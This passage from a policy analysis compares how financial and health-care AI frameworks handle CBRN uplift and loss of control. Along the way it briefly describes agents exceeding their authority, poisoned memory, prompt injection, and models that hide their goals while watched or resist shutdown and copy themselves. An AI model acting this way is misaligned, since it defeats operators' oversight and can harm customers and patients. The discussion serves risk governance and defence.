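A second version of the score includes depth. It replaces the share with the square root of share × adjusted depth, where adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. The 0.1 keeps a sector from scoring zero when documents mention it only in passing. If the documents mentioning both finance and fraud had the same depth as all documents mentioning finance, about 0.39, the adjusted depth would be 0.45. The square root of 0.2 × 0.45 is 0.3, so the divergence would be 0.7.

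The divergence of 0.8 would fall to zero only if every federal document on AI fraud mentioned finance. Many of these documents have no reason to do so, because the taxonomy's fraud entry includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery. The confusion over definitions also affects this example, so the 20% may instead describe documents on cyberattacks and weapons. Squaring also makes negative divergences positive, so giving a sector more attention than its rating implies would raise its score, just as neglect does.

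Hung and colleagues recognize that vulnerability ratings and document shares measure different things. They ask readers to use the scores only to rank sectors, and they treat a wide gap as a reason to investigate further. They point out that finance and health care are heavily regulated under general laws that AGORA excludes. No document in the corpus mentions the welfare of AI systems, and this absence inflates every sector's score. Finance still had the largest breadth gap when the researchers removed AI welfare from the calculation.

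Another difficulty is that a framework has to assign the work of preventing harm, and the institutions vulnerable to that harm may not be able to prevent it. An AI-assisted attack on the payment system could badly damage a bank even if nobody at the bank could have stopped it. The most useful rule might then be one that applies to the model's developer, in a document that never mentions finance.

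### What the experts expected, and whom they held responsible

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how bad each risk could get by 2030. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

On average, the experts estimated that without new safeguards from organizations and governments, dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and cyberattacks and weapons had a 21% chance. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell from about 17% to 9%. The first two risks overlap, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either, so adding their probabilities could count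 the same catastrophe twice.

These are very high numbers for a five-year period, and there are reasons to discount them. The participants were AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they rated only risks they said they knew well. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The definition of catastrophe would also include a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody, so the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. Still, an industry could dismiss these risks as too unlikely only if the experts' estimates were too high by a very large factor.

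The answers about responsibility are more relevant to sector adaptations. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually got 2 or 3, despite being among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harm from dangers such as weapons and misaligned AI.

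This result supports reassigning CBRN uplift from a bank or hospital to the developer. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because the survey had no separate questions about the parts that depend on a deployer's own systems. Each responsibility rating also combined three questions: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose failure would contribute to the harm. Deployers could therefore score low overall even where only they can do a particular task.

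The experts' view of regulators and standards bodies is awkward for anyone adapting a framework to a sector, because these bodies often write or endorse the adaptation. If a regulator leaves out a category because developers should handle it, most of these experts would presumably still expect the regulator to make sure developers do. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may take it.

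Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank had no influence on how they collected, analyzed or reported the data.

### What companies tell their investors

Government documents show what officials ask of an industry. To learn what companies themselves consider important, researchers have turned to annual reports, where listed companies must by law describe their main risks.

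*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings (10-Ks) by over 7,000 US companies for AI-related keywords. About 4% of companies mentioned AI in the risk factors section of their filings for 2020, and 43% did for 2024. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

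Catastrophic risks accounted for almost none of this increase. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the MIT taxonomy to code 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 filings of 50 companies: the ten largest US technology firms, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. They found no sentences about dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks, and their breakdown has no entry for AI pursuing its own goals.

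By contrast, 27 of the 50 companies appear under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". That count may reflect cyberattacks alone, so it does not show that half the companies warned investors about weapons. The researchers describe cyberattacks and fraud as the common themes, and their example comes from Baker Hughes, an energy technology company that expects attackers to use AI against computer systems.

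Jaworski and Sutton devised ten risk categories, and neither CBRN uplift nor loss of control is among them. The nearest category, national security, includes geopolitical instability and threats to critical systems, and it appeared in 2.7% of the 2025 reports. A warning about an agent escaping a company's control would probably have counted as an operational or technical risk, along with ordinary software errors. To test whether their list was missing anything, Jaworski and Sutton had a model label 100 passages without a fixed list, then grouped the labels into broad themes. Every theme fitted one of the ten categories. This suggests that companies rarely wrote about CBRN uplift or loss of control, although the grouping could easily have hidden a single unusual passage.

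An ordinary reason for this silence is that US rules require companies to disclose significant risks to the company or its securities, but not risks to the public. The 50 US filings averaged 11 sentences about legal risks from AI and 5 about all of its risks to society. This is roughly what Power's argument about secondary risks would lead one to expect.

A company may have a policy on a risk that its annual report doesn't mention. Alphabet, one of the ten technology firms, had nothing on dangerous capabilities in its filing, but Stelling and colleagues found that its subsidiary Google DeepMind monitors several of them. Researchers could instead survey companies about the risks they manage, but Jaworski and Sutton point out that surveys are expensive and the answers can be biased.

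Most company reports that mention AI risk give little detail about it. In 2025, 643 of the UK reports mentioned AI as a risk, and Jaworski and Sutton's model classified only 67 of them as substantive. A substantive report had to describe how the harm could come about and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. One example they give is a company that sets aside £5 million to make three AI systems comply with the EU AI Act by a stated date. Nearly 80% of the 643 reports named an area of risk without this kind of detail.

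The gap between mentioning a risk and describing any work on it resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but it may have other causes. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that vague language may be the norm in annual reports, that companies' AI controls may be immature, or that lawyers may worry that a specific statement could be used against the company. A change to the UK Corporate Governance Code may help distinguish between these explanations. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that apply the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked.

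In 2025, AI appeared as a risk in 47% of UK finance reports, 37% of health reports and 20% of energy reports. Finance companies reported AI as a risk most often, although finance had the widest gap in the US federal documents. Nearly two-thirds of the UK finance companies were investment funds, however, which have little in common with high-street banks. Energy's low figure may partly reflect lower use of AI, since only 21% of energy reports described adopting it. None of the three civil nuclear reports mentioned AI, but three reports are too few to judge the industry.

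These broad rates are more reliable than the figures for particular dangers. When Jaworski and Sutton checked their model against 474 passages labeled by a person, it found 97% of the passages that mentioned AI risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged did mention it. The model was much worse at identifying the kind of risk, with labels that overlapped with the human ones by an average of only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The 2.7% for national security could therefore be quite inaccurate.

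## How financial-sector frameworks changed the categories

The frameworks a bank's risk staff use run to hundreds of pages, while its annual report may mention AI risk in a sentence or two. The frameworks' wording therefore shows more clearly what happens to a category when one industry rewrites it. Finance has two detailed frameworks. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, wrote one, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. FINOS, the foundation for open-source software in finance, published version 3 of the other in October.

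### The Treasury-backed framework

Before February, financial firms had NIST's general framework and some white papers from industry groups, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework turns NIST's principles into tasks that a firm can carry out and an auditor can check. NIST and more than 100 financial institutions, from credit unions to multinational banks, worked on it, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, contributed to the framework and sells help in applying it. Its guide outlines the framework's structure well but doesn't review it critically.

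A firm starts with a questionnaire, comparing its practices with descriptions under six headings, such as business impact, use of outside suppliers and data sensitivity. The result places it in one of four stages of AI adoption: initial, minimal, evolving or embedded. A matrix then shows which of 230 control objectives apply at each stage. A firm at the initial stage has 21 objectives to meet, and one at the embedded stage has all 230. A guidebook explains the process, and a separate reference guide gives five sample controls and four samples of evidence for each objective.

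The matrix keeps NIST's four functions, with 81 objectives under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each function contains NIST's own categories and subcategories, and the institute's objectives are listed under the subcategories. For example, under one NIST subcategory in Govern, organizations should understand and document their legal duties. Objective GV-1.1.1, listed under that subcategory, is for the firm to track the laws and contracts that apply to its AI and build them into its procedures.

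The framework also assigns each objective one main principle of trustworthy AI from a list of seven taken from NIST: safety, reliability, security and resilience, fairness, privacy, explainability, and accountability and transparency. It does not sort objectives by the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile, the first of which is CBRN. Each objective also has a risk statement, but ZwillGen, a law firm, describes these statements as broad, and firms may rewrite them to fit their own lists of risks.

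Sorting by principle makes a catastrophic-risk category hard to find, because the principles describe qualities of a good product, whereas the twelve risks are kinds of harm. A chatbot that taught someone to make a toxin, accurately, with clear explanations and without leaking anyone's data, would satisfy several of the seven principles and clearly fail only on safety. A risk manager could quickly pull out every objective on fairness, but would have to read everything under safety and security to find one on weapons.

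Loss of control is more likely to survive in this structure. Manage 2.4, a subcategory in NIST's 2023 framework, covers the ability to override or deactivate an AI system whose results don't match its intended use. KPMG says each subcategory in the matrix generally contains three to five objectives, so the matrix very probably has objectives on switching AI off, though the wording may differ.

CBRN uplift has no such place in the 2023 framework. NIST added it in the 2024 profile, so whether the category was kept depends on how much the institute took from that document. KPMG's reference list includes "NIST AI 600-1 (AI RMF 1.0)", which combines the 2024 profile's number with the 2023 framework's name. The drafters may have used either document or both.

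KPMG's guide illustrates the matrix with only one objective, GV-1.1.1, so it isn't evidence that the drafters left out CBRN uplift or loss of control. Checking this would require searching all 230 objectives and the reference guide for words such as "biological", "weapon", "override" and "shutdown". The institute offers the documents free on its website.

### Duties that grow with adoption

The adoption stages save small firms a lot of work, since a credit union that uses AI only to filter spam has little reason to meet 230 objectives. But the stages measure how much a firm depends on AI, and a credit union with one chatbot may be using the same model as a multinational bank. Catastrophic risk depends more on what the model can do and what it can access.

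A single system can also be more advanced than its owner's stage. Suppose a firm at the minimal stage lets one agent pay its suppliers' invoices. In KPMG's summary of the stages, autonomous decisions appear only at the embedded stage, so objectives written for autonomous systems might not apply to this agent until the firm retakes the questionnaire and moves up. The firm assesses itself, and moving up brings more work.

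The framework is voluntary, as Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* points out, but it could still become the normal standard of care. In its own *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects less aggressive federal oversight but notes that state regulators look to guidance like this to learn what good practice is. The firm also urges auditors to pay close attention to the 400-plus-page reference guide, which is how Edelman thought compliance professionals give a vague rule its practical meaning. Many banks will probably ask for a developer's test for CBRN uplift if the 1,150 sample controls include one, but few will otherwise.

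### What FINOS means by misalignment

The AI Governance Framework (FINOS, 2026) lists risks and mitigations. Version 3 has 24 risks: 11 operational, 10 security and 3 regulatory. None has CBRN weapons or loss of control in its name, though an entry could cover either danger in different terms.

The most likely candidate is RI-14, "Inadequate System Alignment". In AI safety, misalignment means that a model has unintended goals, which is one of the main ways people could lose control of it. FINOS uses the word for coherent-sounding answers that stray from a business purpose, a regulation or a company policy. The entry concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages in a company's documents and passes them to the model with the user's question.

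In one FINOS example, a model summarizes the rules on who can get a loan but leaves out an exception. In another, a customer service assistant gives investment advice, although the bank set it up only to answer questions about accounts. In a third, an assistant uses a casual tone in a formal compliance message.

These failures can break the law or cost customers money, and a bank will encounter them far more often than it will encounter a model with goals of its own. But the two kinds of misalignment need different tests. Staff can check for RI-14 by comparing a sample of answers with the source documents and the bank's policies. A model that hid its goals would do well on that test, because hiding them would involve giving good answers while people were watching.

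The framework's original scope explains its definition of "alignment". According to CDO Magazine, FINOS's working group limited its first draft to ready-made generative AI that firms used internally and connected to their own documents. That draft had 14 risks and 16 controls. An assistant that can only look things up and write text has few ways to escape control, so "alignment" could reasonably mean giving the right answer.

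FINOS has since extended the framework to agents, but *Inadequate System Alignment* still had the same wording in January 2026 as in version 3. A reader who knows the word "alignment" from AI safety could assume that the entry covers agents with unintended goals.

FINOS uses "Model Overreach" (RI-18) to mean staff using a model for work nobody has validated it to do, such as seeking legal advice from a tool built to draft marketing emails. This name, too, could be misread as describing a model that takes more power than anyone gave it.

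### Agents that exceed their authority

*AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) announced the first full version of the framework, which had 34 risks and mitigations in total. Later that year Eberhardt, chief technology officer of the software company Scott Logic, recommended version 2 to firms experimenting with agents. Version 3 has seven risks specific to agents.

| FINOS risk | What happens | Cause |
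|---|---|---|
| RI-24, authorization bypass | An agent acts beyond its permissions, such as a customer service agent that starts making transfers | Misread requests, permissions that grow over time, or an attack |
| RI-25, tool chain manipulation | An agent picks the wrong tool or sends a payment to altered account details | Malicious input |
| RI-26, compromised MCP server | An outside service that the agent relies on feeds it false data | An attack on the service or a dishonest insider |
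| RI-27, poisoned memory | An agent "remembers" to approve every payment to a certain account | Malicious input or tampering with stored data |
| RI-28, multi-agent trust violations | Trouble in one agent spreads to others | Usually an attack, sometimes a design flaw or plain failure |
| RI-29, credential harvesting | An agent collects passwords and access keys | An attacker manipulates or exploits the agent |
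| RI-30, compromised skill or plugin | A downloaded add-on steers the agent and runs code on the user's computer | A malicious or compromised add-on |

(MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data.)

Most of these entries describe an attacker who turns a bank's agent against it. The federal agencies' definition of a control incident covers an agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed, and it excludes such attacks. Only RI-24 and part of RI-28 overlap with that definition. A bank that treated all seven entries as a cybersecurity matter would have good defenses against hackers, but it might not notice an agent that went wrong without an attacker's involvement.

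RI-24 closely matches the part of loss of control that a deployer can address. In one of FINOS's examples, an agent built to look up account balances discovers it can also reach the payment system. In another, an agent combines several permitted actions to achieve something nobody approved. The hospital agent that signed its own medication orders would fit this entry almost exactly.

FINOS gave its reasons for these entries in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its consultation reply to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. FINOS argued that agents can take unauthorized actions at great speed. It asked the board to emphasize risks that come from how a firm builds its agent system, not only from the model inside it.

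In the same reply, FINOS gives practical advice on keeping control. It points firms to Fluxnova, open-source software with approval checkpoints, dual authorization and kill switches. It also advises firms to record decisions and actions rather than rely on logs of a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works, because that reasoning may not reflect what the model did. This is sound advice for any loss-of-control risk, since a record of a transfer stays accurate even if the model explains the transfer wrongly.

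Approval checkpoints may be the weakest of these measures. Participants in a discussion held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the US body that monitors threats to the financial system, reported challenges keeping a human in the loop with agents. The US Treasury's *FSOC AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) lists risk limits among the measures firms are adopting in response. For example, a daily cap on an agent's payments would still work if its human reviewer approved everything without looking, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending customer records to the wrong place.

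None of the 24 risk descriptions deals with an agent that resists shutdown or copies itself to another computer. Kill switches help against an agent that resists shutdown only if the agent cannot disable them. Preventing self-copying is mostly the developer's responsibility, but the bank shares it because it decides whether an agent can reach outside servers.

### What the FINOS index does with CBRN

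FINOS also publishes an index that links its entries to other organizations' documents. Version 1 linked to seven documents, including NIST's generative AI profile. By July 2026, FINOS's *Regulatory References* listed 13, most of them about computer security or financial regulation. FINOS's *Governance as Code* describes the catalogue as "mapped to the rules firms already answer to" and includes the NIST profile among those rules.

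That description could lead a compliance officer to think the catalogue covers all twelve of NIST's generative AI risks. In July 2026, the index page for the profile listed only one section, 2.6, on harmful bias. The page mentioned CBRN, which is section 2.1, only in its one-line description of the profile. FINOS may have added more links with version 3. But the July page shows that a catalogue can claim a mapping to the profile when it matches only one of the twelve sections.

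FINOS's risks and main filtering measures address harmful content in general, but not CBRN uplift specifically. Its entry on "AI firewalls", which inspect a model's inputs and outputs, includes blocking harmful output. In its entry on filtering, FINOS suggests having a second model check each question and answer for problems such as prompt injection, abuse, hate speech and data leakage, and warns that simple keyword filters miss subtler problems.

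A polite question about growing a pathogen contains no abuse, hate speech or customer data, so the second model might let it through unless someone had configured it to check for weapons. Adding a weapons category would be cheap, since the bank would already be paying for the check. The filter still wouldn't measure uplift, because it only sorts messages.

FINOS does have the parts of a good handover to the developer. In its mitigation on contracts, it tells banks to allocate responsibilities between themselves and their suppliers. Its suggested questions cover training data, copyright, privacy, data storage and changes to the model, but not whether the developer has tested for dangerous capabilities. FINOS comes closer in its mitigation on model versions, where it tells banks to ask how a supplier tests new releases and to keep using one fixed version until they have checked the next. This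 helps because a developer's uplift test applies to the version tested, and a silent update could make the result out of date.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one firm or market will spread until the financial system can no longer function, seriously harming the wider economy. The 2008 crisis is the standard example. AI could add to this risk even while working as its owners intended. For example, if many banks used the same trading model, it might lead them all to sell the same bonds on the same morning.

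The EU AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean risk from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It covers large effects on the EU market, as well as harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to assess four systemic risks, including CBRN threats and loss of control.

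| | Finance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk comes from | Links between firms and markets | Capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Main harm | Failure of the financial system and damage to the economy | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
| Who has to manage it | Financial regulators and financial firms | Developers of the models |
| Example | Many banks sell the same assets at once | A model helps someone build a biological weapon |

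One event can be a systemic risk in both the European and the financial sense. If AI agents at several large banks stopped obeying their operators and kept moving money, that would be both a loss of control and a threat to the financial system. An AI-assisted release of a pathogen would be a systemic risk in the European sense from the start, but in the financial sense only if markets or banks began to fail as a result.

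Finance and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", so the two meanings are easy to confuse. A compliance officer at a European bank might find the term in the Act and pass it to the team that runs the bank's stress tests. That team would ask about capital, liquidity and dependence on a single supplier, and could report that the bank had dealt with systemic risk from AI without anyone having considered weapons. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Banks have some protection because most of their own duties under the Act use a different term. Credit scoring, for instance, is a "high-risk" use, and the rules for it apply to the bank as well as its supplier.

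FINOS gives "systemic" a third meaning. RI-28 uses the word for failures that spread through one company's processes, as when a compromised fraud-detection agent clears payments for another agent to send. RI-29 uses "catastrophic" in a similarly local way, for the consequences of stolen credentials, such as a takeover of the bank's computers or a breach of millions of customer records. A large breach could exceed California's $1 billion threshold for damage, but most would fall far short of a mass-casualty event.

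The Treasury released its AI Lexicon alongside the framework. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes the lexicon's goal as clearer communication between legal, technical and business staff. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the drafters concentrated on terms that people use often and that have a specific meaning for AI in finance. By that rule, "systemic risk" would be a strong candidate and "CBRN uplift" a poor one, since bankers rarely use the second term and it has no meaning specific to finance. A term's absence from the lexicon would therefore be weak evidence of how serious the drafters thought the danger was.

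### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. KPMG lists them among the references for the Treasury-backed framework. The American questionnaire rates the firm, while the Singaporean proposal would have each institution keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it.

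If a firm lets one agent pay its invoices, that agent would get its own rating under Singapore's approach, however little AI the firm uses elsewhere. FINOS also has firms classify each system, so the controls depend on what that system does.

The Singaporean proposal also covers generative AI and agents, which the US banking agencies removed from their guidance on model risk management in April 2026. The proposal's controls include human oversight, testing and monitoring, which could preserve a bank's ability to stop an agent, and checks on outside suppliers, which could include asking for the developer's uplift tests. Whether a bank asked would depend a lot on how it rated impact. If it counted harm to itself and its customers but not to anyone else, CBRN uplift would score as low as it does on an ordinary risk register.

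### Outcomes and stated reasons

The six outcomes apply to these texts with some gaps, because a category without a heading may still appear in a control.

| Framework | Category | Outcome | Reason or scope its drafters gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury-backed | Loss of control | Probably kept in part, and conditional on adoption stage | Firms that use little AI can focus on the most relevant controls |
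| Treasury-backed | CBRN uplift | Undetermined | The framework is not an exhaustive list of AI risks |
| FINOS | Misalignment, as a cause of loss of control | Redefined | The first draft covered only internal tools that retrieve documents |
| FINOS | Agents exceeding their authority | Kept | Agents can take unauthorized actions at great speed |
| FINOS | CBRN uplift | At best merged into harmful content | Assurance should apply to defined contexts, not "unbounded" claims of safety |

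The FINOS framework has no risk entry for CBRN uplift, but one of its many mitigations could still address it, so "dropped" would be too strong. The reason given in the table is a general principle that FINOS stated when discussing agents and did not apply to weapons. The principle is still reasonable, because a bank can show that an agent stays within its payment limits but cannot show that a model is safe in every possible use.

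The drafters' broader aims had little to do with catastrophic risks. In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the US Treasury presented the framework and Lexicon as a way to protect consumers, strengthen cybersecurity and resilience, and speed up AI adoption in finance. FINOS gives reputational risk its own entry, and the consequences it lists for agent failures are mainly financial losses, broken rules, disrupted operations and harm to customers. Power's argument about secondary risks would predict such a list, but it could be explained just as well by financial firms writing these documents to solve problems they already had.

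The division-of-labor argument largely supports keeping the deployer's part of loss of control while giving little space to CBRN uplift. The redefinition of misalignment is harder to defend now that FINOS covers agents. An agent that gives accurate answers but misuses its access to the payment system could pass every check under RI-14, and the bank would have to rely on RI-24 to catch it. FINOS could avoid this problem by giving RI-14 a name that describes what it covers, such as "off-purpose answers", and adding an entry for agents that pursue unintended goals.

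FINOS could complete the handover of CBRN uplift to developers by adding a contract question about whether the developer has tested this version of the model for weapons uplift, and what it found. A bank wouldn't need scientists to ask this, but it would need someone to read the answer and know what to do if the developer says no.

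## How health care and the life sciences treat the same categories

Hospitals and drug companies employ toxicologists, microbiologists and chemists, so they are better placed to interpret a developer's test for weapons uplift than a bank, which would need outside help. If industries keep the risk categories they understand, guidance for both should still cover CBRN uplift. But clinicians use AI mainly to treat patients and handle paperwork, while laboratory scientists also use it to design molecules and genetic sequences, and the two groups work under very different guidance.

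### Guidance for American hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published its first AI guidance in September 2025 with an industry coalition that adapts general AI frameworks to health care. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* drew on several sources, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Its drafters warn of wrong diagnoses, biased or opaque tools, leaked patient data, poorly trained staff, disrupted routines and over-reliance on AI. They recommend seven practices:

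- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- quality monitoring
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

The guidance contains nothing about weapons or AI that escapes human control. Its stated scope is the use of AI tools by health care organizations, not their development, which is a fair reason to leave uplift testing to developers. But the drafters never say that developers should do this testing, so CBRN uplift counts as dropped. They may not have noticed the category, since they list NIST's framework among their sources but not the 2024 generative AI profile, where NIST introduced CBRN.

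Leaving out loss of control is harder to defend. None of the seven practices has an equivalent of the override provision in NIST's 2023 framework. Hospitals are asked to monitor their tools and report problems to vendors, but not to make sure they can switch a tool off.

The advice on monitoring also suits tools that answer questions better than agents. It says hospitals should frequently check tools that inform clinical decisions, but that periodic checks are enough for administrative ones. An agent that books appointments and sends messages is administrative, yet it may have access to every patient's record. The damage it could do depends on that access as well as on how directly it affects patient care.

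In 2026 the coalition released detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The playbooks cover vendor oversight and the management of AI tools over their lifetime, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Questions about uplift tests and shutdown plans would fit naturally under those topics. The certification assesses an organization's governance but doesn't evaluate individual AI products, so a hospital could earn it without ever having tested whether its AI agent can be shut down.

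### Control of a decision and control of a system

The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) for a wider audience, including governments and the companies that build AI models. The document covers large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. WHO based it on its six ethical principles from 2021. Under the first principle, "Humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions."

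That sentence covers both systems and decisions, but most of WHO's practical advice concerns decisions. WHO says clinicians should learn to avoid automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without noticing its errors, and patients should know when AI has contributed to their care. These measures help a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis, but they help much less if an agent changes a prescription after the doctor has logged off, because a person can review only what the system shows them.

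WHO largely redefined loss of control as loss of clinical judgment, though it kept some of the original meaning. It suggests that governments require developers to make their models "corrigible", which in AI safety means that people can correct a system or shut it down. WHO doesn't define the word or propose a test for it. It also says that deployers may sometimes have to suspend a model to prevent harm, which they can do safely only if staff can work without it.

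WHO deals more thoroughly with gradual loss of control. It warns that doctors who hand routine work to AI may lose the skill to overrule it, or to work without it during a network failure. Health systems could come to depend on products that their makers stop maintaining. WHO also worries that people will lose their "epistemic authority", their standing as the source of medical and scientific knowledge. These concerns resemble the slow scenarios that Barrett and colleagues describe, but WHO does not cover the fast ones, such as self-copying. WHO was writing in 2023, when most of the products it discussed drafted text or answered questions.

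The WHO guidance also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, and it mentions nuclear weapons only in a comparison with arms treaties. It lists eight risks for developers of general-purpose models to address, from bias to water use, and recommends "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. The omission of these weapons is more surprising than the Joint Commission's because hospitals' inability to test for CBRN uplift can't explain a gap in advice to developers.

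WHO discussed the danger elsewhere. Its guidance on multimodal models mentions the design of new drugs as a benefit but leaves concerns about AI in drug development to a separate publication, which became the discussion paper *Benefits and risks of using artificial intelligence for pharmaceutical development and delivery*, also from 2024. According to CenterWatch's *WHO Examines Risks, Rewards of Using AI in Clinical Trials*, the paper warns that algorithms for finding medicines could identify bioweapons within hours. WHO's page *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* covers the misuse of research and of new technologies, including information technology.

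WHO covered weapons under research and left them out of its clinical advice. This division works for a program that only designs molecules, but less well for a general-purpose model that both nurses and chemists might use.

### The health sector's cybersecurity guides

The Health Sector Coordinating Council is an industry body that advises the US government on threats to health care. Its cybersecurity group has almost 500 member organizations, including hospitals, laboratories and life-science companies, according to the council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). The group published two AI guides in 2026. The first, the council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), adapts practices from NIST's framework and an existing set of health cybersecurity practices. In it, the group warns that hospitals often can't see which AI components their suppliers have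 obtained from subcontractors or open-source projects.

The second, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), preserves much more of the deployer's role in managing loss of control than the Joint Commission's guidance does. It has a five-level scale of AI autonomy. Under the guide, hospital boards should set the highest level they will allow for clinical decisions without being specifically notified, and should see at least quarterly how many systems operate at each level. Every deployment should have a plan for returning to the previous version, and staff should practice working without the system before it goes live. The guide also has sections on agents, the accounts that software uses to log in, and containing AI incidents.

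Like Singapore's proposal for banks, the guide rates each system as well as the organization, so a single highly autonomous agent at a small clinic would still stand out.

The guide is limited to cybersecurity, though, and much of it concerns attackers. The council tells hospitals to maintain a broader AI governance program alongside it. A hospital that adopted only the guide might overlook an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, as might a bank relying on FINOS's agent entries.

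The council's rule for settling disputes also puts patients ahead of other potential victims. If a security risk could endanger patients and nobody has reduced it, the hospital must reject the tool, however useful it is. If a risk doesn't directly threaten patients, the committee may accept it with other safeguards and a deadline for fixing it. A medical chatbot with loosened filters that could help someone poison people outside the hospital might well fall into the second group. Power blamed this kind of undercounting on concern for reputation, but here a sincere concern for patients could have the same effect.

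The guide may cover CBRN uplift under "Dual-Use Considerations", a section of its research chapter. "Dual-use" usually describes work that could serve both beneficial and harmful ends, including weapons. If the section uses the term in that sense, the council has limited the category to research.

| | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, 2025 | WHO guidance on multimodal models, 2024 | Health Sector Coordinating Council, 2026 |
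|---|---|---|---|
| General sources | NIST's 2023 framework, among others | WHO's 2021 principles | Federal and industry frameworks for AI and cybersecurity |
| Main risks | Error, bias, privacy, over-reliance | Error, bias, lost skills, dependence, corporate dominance | Attacks, corrupted data, declining accuracy, supplier failure |
| CBRN uplift | Dropped | Absent, but WHO discusses bioweapons in its drug-development paper | Possibly conditional on research |
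| Loss of control | Dropped, apart from over-reliance | Mostly redefined as control of medical decisions | Deployer's part largely kept, within cybersecurity |

### How a weapons category becomes a check on DNA orders

Biologists who need a gene usually send its sequence to a company that makes and ships the DNA. Anyone who used AI to design a dangerous virus or toxin would probably have to place such an order or own a synthesis machine. The life sciences therefore have a checkpoint between design and physical production that clinical care lacks.

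US health officials first published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010, and AI policy later strengthened that guidance. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a screening framework, which the office published in April 2024 as *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A general worry about AI and biological weapons thus led directly to duties for one industry.

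Screening under the 2024 framework works roughly like this:

1. The company compares each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.
3. It reports suspicious orders to the authorities and keeps records.

The government's leverage comes from research money. Scientists with federal funding were to buy only from companies that said they followed the framework, and makers of benchtop synthesis machines had similar duties.

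| Question | Answer in US policy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to check? | Customers who order a "sequence of concern" | Purchases from companies that don't screen |
| Which sequences? | Those specific to pathogens and toxins on federal control lists, with other sequences known to cause disease or toxicity added from October 2026 | Harmful sequences that nobody has recognized |
| How long? | At least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Shorter pieces |
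| Which AI models? | Under the 2023 order, developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations | Smaller models, and models trained on chemical data |

The figures on sequences come from the 2024 text, and the policy has been unsettled since then. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which ended its reporting threshold for biological models. In May 2025 he told the science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days, but it missed the deadline. Like the previous administration, the Trump administration still wanted companies to screen DNA orders. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stricter screening and for enforcing it instead of relying on companies' own assurances.

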